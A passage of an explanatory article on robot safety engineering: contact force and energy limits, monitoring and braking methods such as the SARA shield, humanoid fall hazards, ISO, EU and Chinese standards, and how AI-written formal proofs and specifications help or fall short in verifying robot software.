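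The proposed limits are less cautious than "onset of pain" suggests. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, following ISO's limits for clamping by fairly sharp objects, so about three people in four would feel at least slight pain at the limit. However, early studies that the paper cites suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. A standard that aimed only to prevent bruises could therefore let robots move about three times as fast. Somebody has to decide how much discomfort workers should accept, just as regulators would have to choose the braking limits for driverless cars.

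### Keeping a protective distance

ISO also permits speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot stops before anyone can reach it. Designers calculate the protective distance needed to stop in time much as they do for a ground robot near moving obstacles. They commonly assume that a person approaches at up to 1.6 metres per second, so each half-second that the arm takes to detect a nurse and stop adds 0.8 metres to the distance. When everyone is farther away than this, the arm can move at full speed and even carry a blade. But if the sensors miss the nurse, the arm may hit her at full speed, whereas an arm with a low enough fixed speed would be safe without detecting her.

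Not relying on sensors makes an arm slow, because its speed has to be safe even in the worst case, a trapped face. For the research arm that Zanella and colleagues studied, the limit is 0.10 metres per second. If the arm could rule out contact with anything except the chest of someone free to move, and calculated its effective mass exactly, it could average 1.55 metres per second. Moving a towel one metre would then take about 0.65 seconds instead of 10, ignoring acceleration and deceleration.

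### Proving that contact stays gentle

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, combine sensing with limits on contact. Their group at the Technical University of Munich had already built a shield for learned controllers, described in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), which stops the arm before any contact is possible. The new version, SARA shield, allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough. It repeats four steps about 167 times a second:

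1. It takes the controller's next movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It calculates a region containing every place that the arm and each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
3. If the regions overlap, it checks whether the arm could trap the body part against a table or another part of the arm.
4. It compares the arm's energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

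As with the safety controllers on aircraft, the main controller needs no proof.

The energy limit depends heavily on the tool's shape. For contact with a hand, it is 0.49 joules for a blunt tool. For an edged tool, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg could move at up to about 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second in these three cases. The blunt limit is stricter than the formula's limit for a free hand because it includes all the arm's energy, even the part that would only push the hand away.

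To measure how much safety methods reduce productivity, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its own work the arm would have completed under each method. The table shows the results for a blunt tool, as a share of what an arm with no safety method would have completed, and whether each method is provably safe under the researchers' assumptions.

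| Safety method | Work completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

ISO permits the fixed speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, but Thumm and colleagues reject it because heavy or sharp robots can still cause injury at that speed. According to the formula, even the empty towel arm would hit a face with about 107 newtons at that speed, which exceeds the limit of 65 newtons.

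When people worked beside the real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the work, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The tasks kept people close to the arm, which favours methods that allow contact. In a workshop where people approached only occasionally, a fixed stopping zone would reduce the robot's output much less. The figures also measure only the robot's output, not the time a person and a robot need to finish a job together. Zanella and colleagues cite findings that such teams can cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people alone, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of any safety method.

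The researchers also made 100 force measurements with five body parts and four tool shapes, and none exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these measurements did not test the tracking. The proof assumes the tracking system's error and delay stay within known bounds. The experiments used a motion-capture system, and laser scanners or depth cameras in an ordinary workplace would have to meet the same condition.

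The proof also assumes that people don't hit the robot hard enough to hurt themselves. A nurse who swings her hand into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the formula's limit of 1.39 metres per second for the lightest arm.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

An arm bolted to a bench can usually be made safe by cutting its power and applying its brakes, but a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over without power. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg topples like a stiff, uniform pole, its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres. The fall releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 500 joules, and the head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues allow 1.6 joules for a blunt blow to the chest. A person in the way wouldn't absorb all 500 joules. Weaker arms and slower walking would hardly reduce the energy released, because it comes from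 the robot's height and weight. A robot half as tall and a quarter as heavy would still release about 63 joules.

The robot could instead kneel or sit down when something goes wrong. Its power supply, motors and balancing software would have to keep working during the emergency, so the designers would again have to verify complex software. They could avoid this by giving the robot a wheeled base wide enough to keep it upright without power, but then it couldn't use stairs or fit through narrow spaces. They could also keep people out of the area where the robot might fall, but then it could hardly do tasks close to people, such as handing someone a towel.

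No published ISO standard deals with this problem yet. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the existing standards for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in someone's home. A second part will deal with installation.

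Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that, according to a guide, none of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published.

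China is at an earlier stage but plans mandatory rules. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced a consultation on planned national standards for humanoid robots, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*.

### Safety functions that learn

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in to perform safety functions.

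This gives designers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. If a neural network recognises the nurse and decides when the towel arm must slow down, it performs a safety function and may need outside assessment. If gearing keeps the arm slow enough that any contact is safe, a network can choose the towels without falling into either category.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or it might also cover the far more common ones that finish training before sale.

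An EU law published in July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation (KAN, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The European Commission still has to write the more detailed rules, which the law firm Taylor Wessing expects by 2 August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Humanoids may be the hardest case under these rules. If a learned controller keeps the robot upright and a fall could injure someone, an assessor could reasonably treat balancing as a safety function. Adding a separate speed limiter wouldn't then exempt the controller from assessment, because a limiter can't stop the robot from falling.

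## Whether AI-written proofs make redesign unnecessary

The team that rebuilt DARPA's drone rewrote its autopilot in a restricted language, partly because proofs about ordinary software took too much work. If AI can now write such proofs with little human work, an owner might be able to verify an existing robot without redesigning it.

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change the economics of formal verification, even though language models often make mistakes. These mistakes do little harm in a proof, because a small, verified checking program rejects any invalid step and the AI has to try again.

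Mathematics shows how far this method can go. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

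### Proofs about software nobody designed for proof

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a similar effort on ordinary software. Working with a company called Theorem, the researchers had Claude prove security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. All of them already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the researchers turned these tests into proofs:

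1. They automatically converted each fuzz test into a formal specification. The test had tried some inputs, whereas the specification covers every input up to 64 megabytes.
2. Claude wrote a proof, in the language of a checker called Rocq, that the compiled program meets the specification.
3. Where the program had a bug, Claude prepared a fix. It found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

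The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. People won't read proofs this long, but they don't need to if the checker accepts them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and they assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. A robot that calls the same library in another way, or has an Arm processor, would need further proofs.

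Other teams have verified smaller pieces of software more thoroughly. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to its machine instructions, in over three million lines of Lean. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

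Experts still help with some AI-written proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a Linux program on a common type of desktop processor from start to finish. Zellic and V12 combined leading AI models with guidance from specialists. They chose to verify machine code because the result doesn't depend on the compiler and the same method works for programs in many languages.

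That choice matters for old robots because a proof about machine code covers the instructions that the processor runs. When Farrell and colleagues verified the debris-catching arm, they had to translate its Python code into another language by hand, so their proofs covered the translation rather than the original code. Claude has also ruled out memory errors, for limited inputs, in libraries whose programmers never planned for a proof. For this kind of property, the argument that redesign is unnecessary largely holds.

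### Why a robot is harder than a library

Each entry point in the Anthropic project processes the bytes it receives and exits. A robot's control program, by contrast, is supposed to keep running, often as several tasks at once, and its safety depends on when each task runs. The most serious faults in the NASA arm controller were a fault recovery that never ended and a command based on an out-of-date status. Neither involved a memory error, so proving that every library on that robot never crashes would not have revealed them.

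In an experiment closer to robotics, Wang, Farrell and colleagues tested SpecVerify on nine cyber-physical systems from Lockheed Martin, in which software controls physical equipment (*Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned English requirements into precise conditions, and a conventional verifier checked the software against them. The reported accuracy was 46.5%, about the same as an existing NASA tool's. Current models would probably do better, since that one dates from 2024. The experiment covered only control software, not the brakes, floors and people that determine whether a robot hurts anyone.

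### What cheap proof does to the cost of redesign

Fisher and colleagues gave two reasons for building a system and its proof together. Making proofs easier to produce mainly weakens the one about programmers' choices. If an AI can easily prove an awkward program correct, it matters less that a tidier one would have been easier to prove.

A rough calculation shows that whether redesign is worthwhile depends on how much AI reduces the effort of redesign as well as the effort of proof. The seL4 kernel took eleven person-years to prove. Suppose that a different system would need the same effort, and that a redesign taking two person-years would halve it, saving five and a half. If AI cuts the proof effort to a tenth, the same redesign saves only 0.55 person-years and is no longer worthwhile. But if AI also cuts the redesign effort to a tenth, the redesign takes 0.2 person-years to save 0.55,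 and is worthwhile again.

AI is already making new software cheaper to build and verify together. In the same project, OpenNET reports, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language from scratch in Rust, for use with the verification tool Verus. A robot's owner also has costs that cheaper software doesn't reduce, such as test flights, new brakes and a second approval from a regulator.

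AI-written proofs may help most after the first proof is finished. Changing a program or its processor can invalidate old proofs, and experts have had to repair them. Proofcraft completed the correctness proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors in April 2024, the proof that programs can't modify data without permission in April 2025, and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. These dates don't measure the hours worked, but a robot using those processors couldn't have all three guarantees until more than two years after the first. An AI that repaired proofs overnight would make it much easier to keep a verified robot up to date.

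### What the old code was meant to do

The other reason to build the system and its proof together is that anyone verifying existing software first has to work out what it should do. Suppose the hospital's linen cart still pauses for a third of a second at every doorway. An AI agent can read the code, comments and years of fault reports much faster than a person can, and suggest that the pause lets a slow sensor catch up. This helps a lot, but if nobody recorded the reason, the suggestion is still a guess.

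Deriving the specification from the code is worse, because any mistake in the code then becomes a requirement. For example, the old program might start braking only when the distance to an obstacle falls below *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the cart's speed and *b* is its braking deceleration. An AI could state this as a rule and prove that the program always follows it, but the rule ignores the delay between decisions. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 m/s² and a tenth of a second between decisions, the cart might be just over half a metre from a wall when it decides to keep going. By the next decision it has 0.4 metres left and needs 0.5 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 metres per second even though the proof is correct.

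This problem mostly didn't arise for the libraries in the Anthropic project. Practically every user wants a library not to crash, so the researchers didn't have to ask its programmers what they had intended. The format that zlib must follow was written down long ago. Few robots have a comparable written specification for their behaviour. *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), by Mike Dodds of Galois, the company that designed the drone's programming language, begins by separating tasks that are difficult from those that are "merely expensive". AI has reduced the expense of writing proofs, but deciding what a hospital wants from its cart remains difficult.

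Bugs that break unwritten rules are also hard for AI to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Of four ways of using language models to look for them, the simplest worked best. A crash in a cart's map software is easy to notice, but a cart that gives way to visitors and never to patients in wheelchairs may run for years before anybody objects.

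### Properties that are false

No prover, human or artificial, can prove that a faulty robot is free of its fault. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain control it should not have. Until programmers fix them, the statement "no ordinary program can take over this computer" is false for Linux, however easy proofs become to produce. The number of flaws also supports the drone team's decision to confine Linux to a partition and assume that an attacker could take it over completely.

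Programmers can fix many such flaws with a few lines of code, as in libexpat, but other flaws are in the design. Kouskoulas and colleagues had to replace the surgical robot's control law because it failed at sharp corners. An AI would probably have found the counterexample sooner, but surgeons would still have felt the tool stick and needed a new control law.

Fisher and colleagues recommended testing for obvious bugs before attempting a proof, since a buggy system can't be proved correct. Cheap AI makes the proof attempt itself a practical way to look for bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude describe part of the company's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Looking for bugs may be the best first use of AI-written proofs on an existing robot, because each failed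 proof points to something that needs repair or, sometimes, redesign.

### When the AI also writes the model and the specification

Finding 16 sets of bugs doesn't show that none are left. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. If an AI writes the model of the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the specification, either may be wrong even though the proof passes the checker.

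An AI-written specification may not describe the actual program. Researchers working on the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a database, implements Raft, a published method that lets several computers agree on shared data. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

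The errors can be small. A model of another program, ZooKeeper, kept old votes alongside new ones, whereas the real code overwrites the old ones. A similar error in a model of the linen cart could keep an old distance reading alongside the latest one.

Proofs about machine code avoid most of this, since no AI has to paraphrase the program, but they need an accurate model of the processor. Such a model takes a lot of labour to build, as Fisher and colleagues noted in 2017, but many projects can share it. When engineers write a separate model of a program, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mistakes with little effort, though it can't prove that the model and the program always agree.

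The specification may also fail to express what people want. For their benchmark FaithformBench, Cornish and colleagues asked an AI to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A specification for the linen cart would have the same flaw if it stored speed as a whole number of metres per second and then assumed a speed of 0.5. Every statement about the cart's braking would be provable, including that it stops instantly.

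Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. A computer accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. If both percentages refer to all the statements, about a third of the accepted ones had the wrong meaning. In a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs, some specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so having a second AI review the first's work is only a partial remedy.

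Runtime Verification, which published the article, sells verification services, so it benefits if writing specifications remains a job for experts. But the benchmark figures come from other researchers and agree with experience elsewhere in robotics, where people wrote the formula that let a nuclear inspection robot ignore nine out of ten radiation warnings.

An engineer can at least test a specification before relying on it. One test is to ask for an example that meets all its assumptions, which would have exposed the impossible value of *x*. Another is to damage the program on purpose, for instance by deleting the cart's brake command, and see whether the proof fails. If it still succeeds, the specification doesn't require braking. When proofs take little effort, an engineer can try hundreds of damaged versions. These tests can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of, such as keeping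 the cart out of a room where a patient is dying.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream and is optimistic about it, but adds that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A hospital buying a cart described as formally verified should therefore ask to see the specification and its assumptions, but it can rely on the proof checker to check the proof.

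### Surroundings without a manual

According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a formal verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The environment was simple for the compiled libraries because every possible input is a string of bytes, so "every input up to 64 megabytes" describes it completely. The environment of a robot in a hospital corridor is harder to model because nobody can list everything that might happen there.

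The 2016 paper proposes working backwards from the system by finding the assumptions it needs to be safe and monitoring them as it runs. The proved braking rule for ground robots has such monitors, but they also show the limit of the approach. On the fastest simulated course, the assumptions about physics failed two-thirds of the time. An AI could have written the proof in minutes, but the assumptions would have failed just as often.

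In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this method to AI systems in general. Their framework has three parts. A world model predicts how an AI's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. For a linen cart with a learned controller, the world model would include how fast people walk and how slippery floors get. The specification might limit how hard the cart may strike someone. The verifier would have to show that the controller stays within this limit in every situation the world model allows, which is not yet possible for large neural networks.

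Andrew Dickson objected to such plans the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson sees similarities between the new framework and the mathematical models structural engineers already use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear. But the framework's supporters hope for strong proofs about the physical world, which are much more than estimates. Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols and can guarantee only an approximation of that world. The most worrying threats from AI involve systems, such as human biology and society, that are too complicated to model well, and nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson doesn't expect better AI to remove these obstacles in time.

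These objections are stronger against a general plan for safe AI than against a proof about one robot. The proof of the braking rule needed only limits on braking, reaction time and obstacle speed, not an exact model of the floor. Such limits are far easier to establish than exact values, and a designer who is unsure can choose more cautious ones, which make the robot slower. For a robot that cooks, lifts patients or talks to confused people, nobody knows a short list of limits that would rule out serious harm, so Dickson's argument applies almost fully.

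In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe systems replied that engineers need to design systems so that their safety can be verified. The supporter expected this need to grow as AI produces more powerful adversaries, and conceded that replacing today's technology could involve great hardship. This applies the argument for design for verification to the robot's surroundings as well as its software. For example, a hospital can give the cart its own corridor so that the world model doesn't have to predict how visitors behave.

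Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for work on the same three parts. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems, including those that control physical equipment. It has funded researchers to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs about neural controllers. One University of Birmingham project is on certificates for systems that involve chance. These certificates resemble the Lyapunov functions used for neural controllers, except that their value only has to fall on average.

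The programme's open funding call is for cybersecurity, where AI-written proofs have already succeeded. A team verifying software can base its model of the processor on the manufacturer's manual. To verify a linen cart, the team would have to measure floors, brakes and walking speeds, then measure again as the brakes wear and the hospital changes its floors.
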